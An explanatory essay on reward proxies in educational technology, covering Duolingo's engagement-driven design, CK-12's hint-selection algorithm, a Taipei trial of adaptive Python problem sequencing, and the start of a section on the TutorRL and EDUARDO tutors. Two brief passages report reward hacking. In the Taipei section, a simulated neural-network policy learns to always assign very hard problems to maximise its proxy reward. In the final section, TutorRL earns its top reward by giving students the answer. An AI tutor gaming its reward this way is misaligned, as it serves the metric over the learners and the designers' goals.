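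A completed lesson is a better reward signal than a tap on the notification because the learner has to do some work, but it doesn't measure learning. The reward is the same whether the learner struggles through the past tense or repeats a greeting from the first week. The algorithm also cannot distinguish a message that made someone want to practise from one that made them feel bad about not practising, although the blog post includes a joke that most people have "probably felt a bit guilty" after dismissing a notification.

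### Streaks, leagues and experience points

The reminders work partly because the app gives people something to lose or win. Deconstructor of Fun, which analyses mobile games as businesses, describes hooks that appeal to different motives and argues that using several keeps any one from losing its effect. Someone with a long streak gets messages about the streak, while a competitive user gets messages about the leagues.

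A streak is the number of days in a row that a learner has practised. It relies on the learner's wish to keep it going. A learner who loses a 3-day streak can rebuild it in three days, but one who loses a 300-day streak needs most of a year. The penalty for missing a day therefore grows with the streak, even though a day of Spanish practice doesn't become more valuable.

In June 2026, Duolingo let anyone who had lost a streak of 30 days or more restore it by completing three lessons in one sitting (PocketGamer.biz, *Duolingo is restoring lost streaks for a limited time*). About 15.4 million people did so, according to Pulse 2.0, and nearly 8 million of them had no active streak when the campaign began. The response showed how much people care about their streak count, even when it no longer records unbroken practice. The campaign also got millions of lapsed learners to do three lessons, which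 might have restarted a habit for some of them.

Experience points, or XP, are the app's general reward for completing exercises. They give learners a sense of progress on days when they can't notice any improvement in the language. Badges rely on people's desire to finish what they start. Von Ahn told Masters of Scale that almost everybody who sees a progress bar three-quarters full will want to fill it.

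XP also decides positions in the leagues, which appeal to competitiveness. In 2022, the app put learners into random groups of 30 each week. Those with the most points moved up a league, and those with the fewest could drop down one. Deconstructor of Fun cites messages such as "Last chance to get promoted!" and a notice that a named rival has taken the learner's place. The way to gain or regain a place is always to do another lesson. Friend streaks, which two people keep up together, add a social obligation, because a learner who skips a day also lets down a friend.

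These rewards mostly depend on taking part. In the experiments that Deci and colleagues pooled, prizes for taking part in an interesting activity tended to reduce people's interest in it once the prizes stopped. Nobody has shown that this happens with Duolingo, which never has to stop its rewards.

Duolingo's game features may be worth more to the company than its lessons. The Next Web argues that chatbots can already hold a conversation in dozens of languages and correct a learner's grammar, so competitors can copy the teaching more easily than the daily habit.

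### When the points become the goal

Hadi Mogavi, Haq and colleagues (2022), in *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning*, studied people who became so absorbed in Duolingo's rewards that they lost focus on learning the language. With the company's permission, they searched its forums for 29 keywords, including "leaderboard", "cheat" and "harmful", and collected 357 posts and 30,618 comments from 2012 to 2021. They also interviewed 15 users who had misused the game features.

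Some of these people cheated, and one paid for a hacking tool to protest a change in the points system. Others "farmed" XP by repeating the easiest lessons or stories. Still others broke no rules but overdid it. One described doing lesson after lesson without taking notes or trying to remember anything, because finishing them felt so satisfying. Another practised until three in the morning to keep up in a league and developed wrist and shoulder pain.

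The reasons also varied. Many users took responsibility, saying they were competitive or treated Duolingo purely as a game. Others felt that the app or the people around them had pushed them into it. One interviewee started cheating after concluding that everybody else in the group already was, and did not want to be the one to drop out of Diamond, the top league.

The leagues could also make sensible practice look like failure. One user complained of dropping out of the Diamond league after earning 800 XP in a week. The app's suggested goals described 50 XP a day as extreme, yet a learner who met that goal every day would have earned only 350 XP, less than half that user's total. The leagues also grouped learners at random, which added to the resentment because a beginner earning points for the Japanese alphabet might be competing against somebody revising French.

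Users described losing confidence and interest as well as time. One interviewee, who had cheated to the top of a Chinese course, found that most of his answers were wrong when he didn't cheat. Another came to see real learning as an obstacle to collecting points. A forum user reported that their brother abandoned his account after losing a 110-day streak. If this is common, streaks drive some learners away as well as keeping others, and the company's retention figures would include both effects.

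The study can't show how common any of this is. About 21% of the forum material contained complaints about misuse, but the researchers had searched for words such as "cheat", so the figure doesn't apply to users in general. The forum users had an average streak of about 200 days, which suggests that they cared about the app more than most. All 15 interviewees took part because they had misused the features, and none had got beyond an elementary level in the language. The researchers didn't test what participants had learned or compare them with similar people who used the app without points. Learners who would have quit within a week without the leagues had no reason to appear in the study.

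It does show that some people put in long hours for the points and believe they learned little. An engagement measure would still rate the app as highly successful for these users, including the person practising at three in the morning.

Many of the users' suggestions would reduce engagement as Duolingo measures it. Users wanted the option to turn off the leagues, and they wanted to earn fewer points for repeating old lessons. One interviewee, who could study only at weekends, asked for a weekly streak. That would have suited this learner better but removed a reason to open the app on weekdays, and Duolingo's main target is for daily users.

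### How much do users learn?

Von Ahn said that Duolingo is about as effective as a classroom. The main evidence for this is *Evaluating the reading and listening outcomes of beginning-level Duolingo courses* (2021), by Xiangying Jiang, Joseph Rollinson and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company. They tested 135 learners of Spanish and 90 of French in the United States. On average, these learners did about as well in reading and listening as university students at the end of their fourth semester.

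That is an impressive result for a free app, but everyone in the sample had completed the beginners' course, so the study shows what Duolingo can do for people who stay and leaves out everyone who quit. These learners also had little or no earlier knowledge of the language and said they had used no other learning tool. The university students had stayed too, since they had reached a fourth semester, so the comparison isn't obviously unfair. But it doesn't show how many people who start each kind of course get that far. The tests also did not cover speaking or writing.

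The earlier *Duolingo Effectiveness Study* (Rumen Vesselinov and John Grego, 2012), which the company commissioned, tested learners of Spanish before and after eight weeks. It estimated that a beginner would need about 34 hours on the app (range 26 to 49) to cover the first semester of a college course. It has a similar problem, because its final group included only learners who had used the app for at least two hours.

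Independent evidence is more limited. In *Mobile-assisted language learning: A Duolingo case study*, Shawn Loewen and colleagues (2019) followed nine people who studied Turkish on the app for a semester. The learners improved, and those who spent more time on the app tended to improve more, but their motivation varied and some found the teaching material frustrating. The sample is far too small to reliably estimate how much people learn from an hour of practice.

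In *The effects of frequency, duration, and intensity on L2 learning through Duolingo*, Sudina and Plonsky compared how often and how long people practised with their progress in the language, using a larger group of 287 learners of Spanish or French. The learners chose how much to practise, which is much closer to normal use of the app than a laboratory study would be. But people who choose to practise more may also be more motivated or better at languages, which could also explain their progress. Sudina and Plonsky measured motivation and grit, which helps, but only random assignment would deal with the differences they didn't measure.

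None of these studies compares Duolingo with a version that teaches more per hour but entertains less, so they can't show whether von Ahn is right to trade some learning per hour for engagement.

### The five-percent problem

The strongest support for putting engagement first comes from software that schools buy and pupils hardly use, which Laurence Holt described in Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024). Khan Academy, a non-profit maths site, reported a gain of 0.26 SD for students who used it for the recommended 30 minutes or more a week, but only 4.7% of the students in its study did so. If those students gained 0.26 SD and everyone else gained nothing, the average gain would be about 0.01 SD, too small for most trials to detect.

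Holt found similar claims for other maths programs, with reported effects of 0.14 to 0.22 SD among students who followed the recommendations. The share of students who did so was similarly low. Even these figures may overstate the programs' benefit, because the few students who use a program as recommended might have done well with pencil and paper.

Von Ahn is right that engagement comes first in the sense that a program almost nobody uses can't teach much. But low use in schools often has causes that a streak wouldn't fix. Holt cites a study of the program DreamBox in which teachers' and schools' practices explained more of the variation in use than students' preferences did. In another classroom, a game element discouraged students from getting help. They avoided the explanatory videos because the program counted watching one as a hint and took away points.

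Oreopoulos and Low's trial in Tennessee suggests that schools can increase practice by scheduling it. The schools put Khan Academy and its chatbot tutor into remedial sessions that students already had to attend, and practice on the site rose by about 30 minutes a week. The gains in maths were concentrated in the second year, when practice was highest. The gains per hour were close to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without a chatbot, so practice time was probably what mattered. This supports von Ahn's view that hours are important, although the schools obtained those hours through required sessions rather than the fear of losing a streak.

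More engagement doesn't guarantee more learning, especially when use starts very low. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials of an AI reading program in elementary schools. Some children used the program on their own, and others used it with a human helper who encouraged them but did not teach reading. The helpers raised the number of stories children read by 71% in one district and 80% in the other, but reading scores did not improve.

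Those percentages sound large because the children had been using the program so little. Nearly half of those working alone never used it. The helpers added about one minute a week in one district and four in the other (roughly 22 and 98 minutes over the whole trial), while the provider recommended at least 30 minutes a week. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if children used the program as much as recommended.

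A maths tutor called Goblins had more success in getting pupils to use it. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, during the 2025–26 school year. Teachers chose the problems, and an AI tutor helped pupils through text, speech or a virtual whiteboard. Pupils could talk to a cartoon of their own teacher, and the tutor could speak Spanish and six other languages. Jing Liu, who led the research, thinks this is partly why it reached some pupils who are often hard to engage, such as those still learning English.

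Half the pupils solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 SD higher on a standardised maths test at the end of the year than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all. The study can't show that Goblins caused the difference, because pupils who chose to do more maths may have been keener on it already. Two problems a week is also very little practice. The Tennessee students did about half an hour more each week and gained less, so some of the 0.11 SD difference is probably due to which pupils chose to use Goblins most. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, hopes to follow it with a randomised trial.

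Whether Goblins escaped the five-percent problem depends on how much use counts as enough. Half the pupils reached two problems a week, but only 6% used it for half an hour a week, the amount that makers of such software more often recommend.

### Would the extra time repay weaker teaching?

To find out, Duolingo would have to compare two versions of a course and test everyone who started, including those who quit. In a hypothetical comparison, 1,000 beginners get a demanding course and another 1,000 get an easier one with more game features. For simplicity, assume that those who quit learn nothing and that an hour of the demanding course teaches one unit of Spanish.

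| | Demanding course | Easier course | Easier course, with point farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners who stay | 200 | 350 | 350 |
| Hours per learner who stays | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Units learned per hour | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Units per learner who stays | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Total units learned | 8,000 | 14,000 | 7,000 |

Testing only the people who stayed would be unfair to Duolingo, because it would show no difference between the demanding course and the easier one and would miss the easier course's advantage, which is that more people stay. But if learners spend much of the extra time farming points, the easier course teaches less in total, even though people spend more than twice as many hours on it. The engagement figures are identical in the last two columns. With these numbers, the easier course teaches more in total only if it teaches more than about 0.46 units per hour.

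A trial should assign new learners to the two versions at random and test all of them, without the app, on a date fixed in advance. Six months would give the habit time to matter. The test should include speaking and writing, and the researchers should record hours, because a small gain may not be worth another 100 hours of study. They should also ask what the app replaced. An extra half-hour on Duolingo is probably a better use of time than half an hour on TikTok, but perhaps not better than a conversation class.

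Turning off streaks and reminders for a random half of each group afterwards would show whether people had formed a habit of studying or were only keeping their streaks going. Duolingo already tests new notifications on small groups of learners before sending them to everyone, so it knows how to run this kind of experiment. The hardest part would be persuading people who had deleted the app to take a Spanish test.

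## CK-12: choosing hints for a million students

The CK-12 Foundation is an American non-profit that gives away school materials online, including six science courses with practice questions. When a student gets a question wrong, the software shows one piece of help and asks the student to try again. A bandit algorithm chooses which help to show for each question, based on earlier students' results. Schmucker and colleagues, who include staff of the foundation, built this system to improve learning, but for many questions it optimises only whether the student gets the same question right on the second try.

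### Six responses to a wrong answer

In a practice session, the software picks questions to match the student's estimated ability. The session ends when the student has ten correct answers or the questions run out. After a wrong first answer, the software can respond in six ways:

- a hint of one or two sentences, or an illustration
- a paragraph from the lesson
- definitions of key words in the question
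- removing one of the options, if the question has options
- the first letter of the answer, if the student has to type it
- no help, just a request to try again

Subject specialists wrote all the help, usually three to seven options per question. For much of the 2022–23 school year, the software chose among these options at random so that their effects could be compared. About a million students received help more than 23.8 million times in total. Because the choice was random, stronger students were no more likely to get one option than another, so any reliable difference in results came from the help itself.

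Schmucker and colleagues analysed 43,355 responses to 10,210 questions, and had data from at least 100 uses of each response. Those were a minority of the questions, but mistakes are concentrated in relatively few questions. In biology, 15% of them produced 80% of the wrong answers.

One biology question was about integral monotopic proteins, which attach to a cell membrane from only one side. The table shows how students did after each response. The last column gives the student's estimated ability at the end of the session, where higher is better.

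| Response | Correct on second try | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 31% | −0.17 |
| Hint: "mono-" means single | 69% | 0.20 |
| Hint: "integral" means essential | 26% | −0.22 |
| Paragraph from the lesson | 77% | 0.09 |
| Definitions | 26% | −0.23 |

Specialists had written all four pieces of help, but two of them left students less likely to succeed than no help. The paragraph about which side of the membrane these proteins attach to worked best on the second try. Students who got the hint about "mono-" had higher estimated ability, perhaps because they could use the prefix again, but each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.12, so the difference between the hint and the paragraph could be due to chance.

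### Building a reward from the logs

The designers of the practice software said their main aims were to increase students' knowledge and engagement. The software can't measure either directly, so the researchers and subject specialists drew up a list of proxies they could calculate from the logs.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Second attempt | Whether the student gets the question right after the help |
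| Next question | Whether the student gets the next question right |
| Later accuracy | The share of later questions the student gets right first time |
| Estimated ability | First answers to all questions in the session, adjusted for difficulty |
| Session success | Whether the student reaches ten correct answers |
| Response time | Average seconds spent on later questions |
| Confidence | The student's own rating, from 1 to 3, at the end |

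The reward combines two of these:

$$R = 0.4 \times \text{correct on second attempt} + 0.6 \times \text{estimated ability}$$

A correct second attempt counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. In the protein example, the "mono-" hint has an average reward of 0.4 × 0.69 + 0.6 × 0.20, or about 0.39, and the paragraph has 0.36. The researchers included the first term because they expected students to stay engaged if they could get past a question they were stuck on. The second term is meant to reward help that is also useful for other questions.

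They chose the weights after trying different combinations on 178 biology questions where the choice of help made a detectable difference to estimated ability.

| What the algorithm optimised | Correct on second try | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random help) | 50.1% | 0.146 |
| Second attempt only | 67.2% | 0.250 |
| Estimated ability only | 60.6% | 0.332 |
| Combined reward | 63.7% | 0.332 |

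On these questions, optimising only the second attempt produced a little over half of the available improvement in ability. The combined reward produced all of it and got more students past the question than optimising ability alone did.

### Why noise favours the second attempt

For most questions, the algorithm can't identify which help improves ability the most, because one hint makes little difference to a student's ability estimate. The estimate depends on every question in the session, including those answered before the help appeared. A second attempt at the question, by contrast, comes straight after the help and depends heavily on it.

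The table shows the average gap between the best and worst responses to a biology question. The last column uses the 16/d² rule of thumb to estimate how many students a reliable comparison would need.

| Measure | Gap between best and worst | Standard deviation | Gap in SD | Students needed per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt | 0.230 | 0.47 | 0.49 | About 70 |
| Estimated ability | 0.302 | 1.90 | 0.16 | About 640 |
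| Session success | 0.042 | 0.29 | 0.14 | About 760 |

These numbers are optimistic because the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high and the lowest too low, which exaggerates the gaps between responses. Telling the best response from the second best takes more data than telling it from the worst. Across the six courses, Schmucker and colleagues found significant differences between responses in second-attempt success for 70.5% of questions. They found significant differences in estimated ability for only 11.0%, and about 5% would show them by chance alone.

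If an algorithm simply picks the response with the highest average ability, it will therefore often pick one that was lucky. The researchers found that such choices often did badly on data the algorithm had not seen. They dealt with this by letting the algorithm choose an objective separately for each question:

1. It finds the response with the highest average combined reward.
2. It finds the response with the highest success rate on the second attempt.
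3. It tests whether the combined reward is significantly higher for the first response than for the second.
4. If so, it uses the first response. Otherwise, it uses the second.

For the protein question, the "mono-" hint is ahead by 0.03 on the combined reward, but the margin of error is about 0.11, so the rule would choose the paragraph. If the true difference is 0.03, the algorithm would need about 5,000 students per response to have even a 50% chance of choosing the hint, and it had fewer than 1,000.

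A good argument for this rule is that, for the average question, optimising second-attempt success was also the best way to improve ability and session success, because it is much less noisy than those measures and tends to rise with them. However, the correlations were weak. Among responses to the same question, second-attempt success had a correlation of 0.27 with estimated ability and only 0.04 with success on the next question.

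The rule also makes the designers' stated objective less important. Across all 1,336 biology questions analyzed, the researchers used the same procedure to train policies for second attempts, ability, session success and the combined reward. Success rates on second attempts were all between 66.0% and 66.6%, and ability estimates were between 0.101 and 0.105, so optimizing only for ability would have produced nearly the same tutor as optimizing only for second attempts.

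A second-attempt objective can reward help that makes the question easier without teaching anything. A student who has chosen one wrong option out of four and now guesses among the other three has a 33% chance of success. If the software removes another wrong option, the chance rises to 50%, although the student knows no more science. The final policy removed an option for 27% of multiple-choice questions and gave the first letter for about a third of questions with typed answers. Some of this help may be useful, since a first letter can prompt a student to recall a word, but a correct second attempt doesn't show whether the student recalled the word or guessed it.

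### The live comparison

In spring and summer 2023, the researchers compared the learned policy with random help in more than 166,000 practice sessions, with about 34,000 students in each group. The table shows the policy's improvement over random help. Its effects on ability, given in standard deviations, are calculated from the published margins of error.

| Course | Correct second attempts (percentage points) | Estimated ability (SD) | Successful sessions (percentage points) |
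|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 9.8 | 0.07 | 3.6 |
| Life science | 8.3 | 0.08 | 4.3 |
| Physical science | 7.4 | 0.02 | 2.6 |
| Earth science | 6.5 | 0.06 | 3.5 |
| Chemistry | 4.5 | 0.04 | 2.3 |
| Physics | 4.0 | 0.02 | 1.1 |

The learned policy did better in every comparison, though its effects on ability in physics and physical science, and on successful sessions in physics, could be due to chance. The effects on ability are small, but the foundation gets them at almost no cost by choosing better among hints it already has. In biology, the share of successful sessions rose from 67.6% to 71.2%, so about one in nine sessions that would otherwise have been unsuccessful now succeeded.

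Random help is a weak baseline because it includes the harmful hints. The researchers also used the earlier data to compare the learned policy with always showing the paragraph. The learned policy raised second-attempt success from 61.5% to 67.3%, but session success only from 83.7% to 84.0%.

The training data also left out sessions in which a student answered fewer than five questions. This removed students who had barely started, but a response that made students quit that early would have lost no reward. This is an odd gap, since engagement was one of the designers' two aims. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* counted dropout alongside learning gains and the number of assignments when judging a scheduler for online courses.

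Schmucker and colleagues also tested whether different students needed different help. They tested 7,458 responses using information about each student, such as ability and speed. Choosing help individually significantly improved second attempts for only three of those responses and ability for only one, so the system shows the same help to everyone who misses a question. It has little scope to manipulate students, because it can't single out those who respond to pressure and none of its six responses applies pressure. The greater risk is that it learns to get students through questions without teaching them much.

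None of the measures is a delayed, unaided test. The ability estimate comes closest because it uses first attempts, but students make those attempts in the same session as the help and can ask for a hint before answering. Most of the questions also test recall of facts, so a student could do well on them that day and forget the material by the following week.

### Earlier tutors that learned how to teach

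Some earlier systems did use test results as the reward. In *Do Micro-Level Tutorial Decisions Matter*, Chi (2009) trained Cordillera, a physics tutor, to decide whether to ask a student for the next step or explain it, and whether to ask for a justification. The reward was the student's normalised gain, multiplied by 100. For one physics principle, the tutor learned to ask a question whenever less than 160 seconds had passed since its last decision about that principle.

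An earlier version gave a reward of +100 to students in the top half for learning gain and −100 to those in the bottom half, so a student just above the middle received the same reward as the best student. Students who used that version learned no more than earlier students whose tutor made these decisions at random, though Chi did not randomly assign students to the two groups.

For the final experiment, Chi trained one policy with the gains themselves as the reward and a second with a reward that rose as learning fell. The 29 students taught with the first policy had an average normalised gain of 0.48, compared with 0.31 for the 28 taught with the second. Both tutors covered the same material and asked for the next step about 76% of the time, so the difference in gains probably came from when they asked. This mattered because, as *An evaluation of pedagogical tutorial tactics for a natural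 language tutoring system* points out, there had been little evidence that such decisions affect learning when the content stays the same.

A policy trained to teach badly is an even weaker baseline than random help. However, students with the better policy also learned more than earlier students who had received random decisions, while students with the "bad" policy did about as well as that earlier group. Chi had so few students that rewarding real test gains required learning general rules that applied to many steps. CK-12 had a million students but divided them among tens of thousands of separate hints.

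A more immediate reward can work better even when the real goal is a later exam. *Exploring Induced Pedagogical Strategies Through a Markov Decision Process Framework* (Shen, 2018) describes a logic tutor that chose between giving students a problem to solve and showing them a worked solution. Policies trained on immediate rewards led to better scores on an in-class exam than policies trained on delayed rewards, but only among students whose results depended on the policy. This supports CK-12's use of quick feedback, but unlike CK-12, Shen checked the result against an exam outside the tutor.

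Results elsewhere have been mixed. A review of the literature up to the end of 2018 found 41 experiments that compared learned teaching policies with other ways of choosing activities. The learned policy beat every alternative in about half of them. It did best in tasks such as memorising foreign words, where psychologists already had good models of forgetting, and beat the alternatives in 11 of 14 experiments. It never clearly beat them at ordering connected topics, such as the parts of a course on fractions. Many of the experiments in which the learned policy succeeded compared it only with random choices or other weak alternatives.

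### Testing the whole policy

CK-12 could run a delayed test of the policy as a whole, though not of each of the 43,355 responses. By the same rule of thumb, detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 6,400 students per group. The live comparison had about 34,000 per group, so the foundation could invite both groups to take an unaided quiz a week later and still have enough data if four in five students ignored it. It would need to check that similar students in each group took the quiz. The results would show whether the group that got more second attempts right had also learned more science, but not which hint to use for a particular question, such as one about membrane proteins.

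## The Taipei Python course: sequencing problems for learning

A trial in Taiwan tested a whole teaching policy with an exam that students took without help, which CK-12 has not yet done. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same lessons and the same chatbot tutor, and only the order of their practice problems differed. Students whose problems an algorithm had chosen did better on the exam and spent longer practising, although the software gave them no streaks or points.

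### Two ways to order the problems

The course had ten modules, each with video lectures and a bank of 40 practice problems at four levels of difficulty. Homework was usually 15 problems per module. Students wrote programs, repaired faulty ones or judged whether statements were true, and they had to solve each problem before they could see the next. They could submit as many attempts as they liked. The researchers instructed the chatbot not to give answers away, because some of them had found in an earlier trial in Turkey that students relied too heavily on a chatbot that gave answers.

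The researchers randomly assigned 1,047 students to a fixed or an adaptive order. The fixed order went from easy to very hard within each module, as homework often does. In the adaptive order, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem. Both groups had to solve at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems per module. Students who finished the homework and passed the exam earned a government-endorsed certificate that they could use in college applications.

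### Estimating a hidden state

Bayesian knowledge tracing, the method behind Cognitive Tutor's mastery estimates, would have worked badly here because it relies on whether an answer is right. Students rarely wrote a working program on the first try, and all had to get it right before moving on. Chung and colleagues instead estimated how many serious attempts a student would need to solve a standard problem. A language model read each student's submissions and counted only those that changed the program's logic, so correcting a typo didn't count. This count explained 14% of the variation in students' results, compared with 8% for the raw number of attempts.

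The algorithm describes a student's progress through a module with three hidden numbers. The first, c₁, sets how far the student starts from their best level. The second, c₂, is that best level, meaning the number of attempts the student would still need after unlimited practice. The third, τ, is learning speed. The expected number of attempts, E, starts at c₁ + c₂ and falls after each problem:

$$E_{\text{new}} = c_2 + (E - c_2)\,e^{-\tau(1.2 + a)}$$

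Here a is the problem's difficulty, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). The formula assumes that harder problems teach every student more.

The algorithm estimates the hidden numbers with a particle filter. The filter keeps a list of candidate students, or particles, drawn from earlier data. Each candidate has its own three numbers and a probability of matching the real student. After every problem, the filter raises the probability of candidates that predicted the observed number of attempts well and lowers the probability of the others.

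Suppose a student is equally likely to be a fast learner (τ = 0.5) or a slow learner (τ = 0.1), and that either would start out needing five attempts and eventually need one. On an easy first problem, the model predicts about 2.9 serious attempts for the fast learner and 4.1 for the slow one. The probability that the student is a fast learner rises from 50% to 63% if they take two attempts, and falls to 22% if they take seven.

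Conversations with the chatbot affect only the starting probabilities for each module. A separate model predicts whether the student will be a fast or slow learner, using records from earlier modules, including a score for the quality of the student's chats. Asking what a line of code does earns a higher score than asking for the answer. In simulations based on a small pilot course, removing the features that came from language models lowered the algorithm's average reward only from 0.942 to 0.935, out of 1. The trial had no adaptive group without these features, so it can't show whether they helped real students.

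### What the planner maximises

For each of the four difficulty levels, the planner simulates 50 possible futures of ten problems and averages their total reward. It then assigns the next problem at the level with the highest average. After the student solves that problem, the filter updates its estimates and the planner runs again.

Chung and colleagues describe this as looking for the sequence with the highest performance, but they reward matching a problem's difficulty to the student's estimated skill rather than a predicted exam score. The reward is 1 for a match and falls by 0.25 for each level of mismatch. A student should get easy problems until they have closed 40% of the gap between their starting level and their best level, medium ones until 60%, hard ones until 80%, and very hard ones after that. The researchers set these thresholds by hand. They decided against rewarding mastery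 alone because that would ignore whether students were engaged and found the problems rewarding.

With the numbers above, and ignoring the required minimum at each level, the fast learner should get one easy problem, one medium problem and then very hard ones. The slow learner should get five easy, two medium and two hard problems before the very hard ones. The idea comes from psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of work that challenges a student but is still within reach. The Hechinger Report explains that students get bored when problems are too easy and frustrated when they are too hard.

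The reward is still a proxy, and another algorithm exploited it. When the researchers trained a neural network in simulation on the same reward, it learned to choose very hard problems every time. The likely reason is the assumption that harder problems teach more. After a few unsuitable problems, a simulated student reaches the level where very hard ones are suitable, and the network then earns the full reward for the rest of the module. By the reward formula, treating the slow learner this way would earn 85% of the maximum over 15 problems. Unlike a simulated student, a real one can give up before reaching that level. The researchers retrained the network with a larger penalty for starting with problems that are too hard.

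### The exam results

The two-hour exam was on paper, with no digital devices. Students worked out what short programs would print and wrote longer ones by hand. Those with the fixed order averaged about 32 points out of 100, and those with the adaptive order scored 3.6 points more.

| Students | Effect of adaptive order (SD) |
|---|---|
| Main sample | 0.156 |
| Main sample, adjusted for background | 0.150 |
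| Beginners in Python | 0.215 |
| Students with some Python experience | 0.008 |
| Less selective schools | 0.173 |
| More selective schools | 0.039 |

The adjusted effect has a 95% margin of error of about 0.13 SD, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Beginners seem to have gained the most, which makes sense if they differ more in how fast they learn. But the difference between beginners and experienced students narrowly missed statistical significance, and the difference between types of school could easily be due to chance.

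The main sample has 770 students. Following their preregistered plan, the researchers left out 94 students who dropped out or missed the exam and 29 they had flagged for cheating. They also left out 154 students in their final year of school, who took an accelerated course that began before the algorithm was ready and had adaptive problems for only about half of it. That is a sensible reason to expect a smaller effect among these students, but including them lowers the estimate to 0.116 SD, and it is no longer statistically significant.

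### Six to nine months of schooling?

Chung and colleagues write that, by some estimates, the 0.15 SD gain equals six to nine months of schooling. The conversion draws on *Equivalent Years of Schooling* (Evans and Yuan, 2019), which compared the reading skills of adults with different amounts of schooling in five low- and middle-income countries. Each extra year of school was associated with literacy scores 0.15 to 0.21 SD higher. For Taiwan, Chung and colleagues used a faster rate of 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year, which gives the range of six to nine months.

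A month's progress in literacy is a poor unit for measuring progress in Python, because people build up literacy over many years, whereas a beginner can learn to write simple programs within a few months. Angel Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate", and Hamsa Bastani, another of the researchers, said in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* that it was hard to do precisely. Kraft's benchmarks are more useful. By those benchmarks, 0.15 SD is above the median but not large, which is a good result for changing the order of homework.

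### Did engagement cause the gain?

Both groups completed almost exactly the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent about three minutes longer on each. According to The Hechinger Report, the adaptive group practised for about an hour per module and the other group for half an hour or less, a difference of at least five hours over ten modules. The gain required no more teaching time or work for teachers, as the researchers say, but it took more of the students' own time.

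Chung and colleagues used mediation analysis to test whether this extra effort explained the higher scores. The method divides an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, here practice time, and a part that doesn't. They estimated how much the adaptive order increased practice time, and how much higher students scored when they practised longer than similar students in the same group. Multiplying these two estimates gives the indirect effect, the part that passes through practice time. In one version of the analysis, the adaptive order added 173 seconds per problem and each extra minute went with a score about 0.08 SD higher, for an indirect effect of 0.23 SD.

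The researchers' main version gave lower figures. It treated time and attempts separately, so the rows below describe the same gain in two ways and shouldn't be added together.

| Mediator | Effect through the mediator (SD) | Remaining effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 0.185 | −0.030 |
| Total attempts | 0.149 | 0.003 |

The remaining effects are close to zero, so the analysis attributes essentially all of the gain to engagement. The paper's supplement gives slightly different figures (0.193 SD through time and 0.153 through attempts), but they lead to the same conclusion.

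This is weaker evidence than the comparison of exam scores. The researchers assigned the order of problems at random, so it probably caused the gap in scores, but nobody randomly assigned students to practise for longer. A student who loves puzzles may spend more time on each problem and also read about Python at the weekend, and the analysis would attribute the benefit of both to practice time. Imai, Keele and Tingley, who introduced the method in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, show that it must assume that no unmeasured factor of this kind influences both the mediator and the outcome, an assumption that data can't confirm even in a randomised experiment.

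Chung and colleagues adjusted for differences such as school grades, earlier programming experience and stated motivation. They calculated that the indirect effect would disappear if the unmeasured influences on practice and on exam scores were correlated at about 0.3. They consider that moderately robust, but keenness or general ability could plausibly produce a correlation of that size.

The extra time may also reflect harder problems more than greater interest. The adaptive group got harder problems on average and had to solve each one to continue, so some of these students may have been stuck for longer. The gap in difficulty could have been large. In the simulations, the average difficulty on a scale from 0 to 3 was 0.8 for the fixed order, which had nine easy problems out of 15, and 2.7 for the adaptive order. The researchers describe the adaptive group's problems in the trial only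 as "somewhat" harder.

The researchers checked whether difficulty alone could explain the gain by using data from the pilot course, which had assigned some students problems of random difficulty. Harder problems had no statistically significant effect on exam scores, but with only 28 students, the analysis could easily have missed a large effect. It also suggested that harder problems mainly helped students who already knew some Python, whereas the students who gained in the trial were beginners. This counts somewhat against the difficulty explanation. A third trial group, given a fixed but harder sequence of problems, would have tested that explanation much better.

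### Engagement without streaks

Suitable difficulty is still a plausible source of engagement. A student who can solve a problem with effort has a reason to keep trying, and the effort is part of how they learn. The adaptive group also had better conversations with the chatbot, as scored by a language model, with more questions about concepts and fewer requests for answers. Harder problems may also have prompted better questions.

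The planner could choose only the difficulty of the next problem, and its model of a student had no variable for motivation, so it had no incentive to change what students wanted. The designers chose the reward partly because they expected suitable problems to keep students engaged. The vocabulary system AI-Tutor, by contrast, does have an incentive to make learners more willing to stay.

The Taipei students had volunteered for the course, many were highly motivated, and they had to finish the homework to get the certificate. A Duolingo user who is stuck on a very hard exercise can close the app. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict von Ahn's view that an app has to frustrate its learners less than a classroom would. The trial suggests that difficulty matching can get more effort out of students who already have a reason to finish, which is different from bringing people back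 every day.

Most students did no more problems than the course required, so neither group showed much extra voluntary practice. There is also no sign that the adaptive order kept more students in the course. The researchers excluded 26.7% of students from the fixed group and 26.2% from the adaptive group, for all reasons combined. The similar rates make it less likely that dropouts distorted the comparison, but different kinds of students could have left each group. Those who quit have no exam scores, so the effect of the harder problems on their learning is unknown.

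The researchers asked about motivation only once, after the introductory module. In the adaptive group, 44% of students said their main reason for taking the course was to learn skills for the AI era, compared with 32% in the fixed group. The difference was probably due to chance, and adjusting for it and other background differences barely changed the effect on exam scores. The researchers did not record whether students went on to write programs that weren't assigned. The exam came within about two weeks of the last homework deadline, so it didn't measure how much Python the students remembered months later.

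## TutorRL and EDUARDO: language models trained on a simulated student's gains

The Taipei researchers told their chatbot not to give answers away. A group based at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, has tried to train language models to do the same by rewarding a tutor when a simulated student, also a language model, improves. The first system, TutorRL, could get the highest reward by telling the student the answer. The second, EDUARDO, tests the student on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden, but it also needed a separate rule against handing over solutions.

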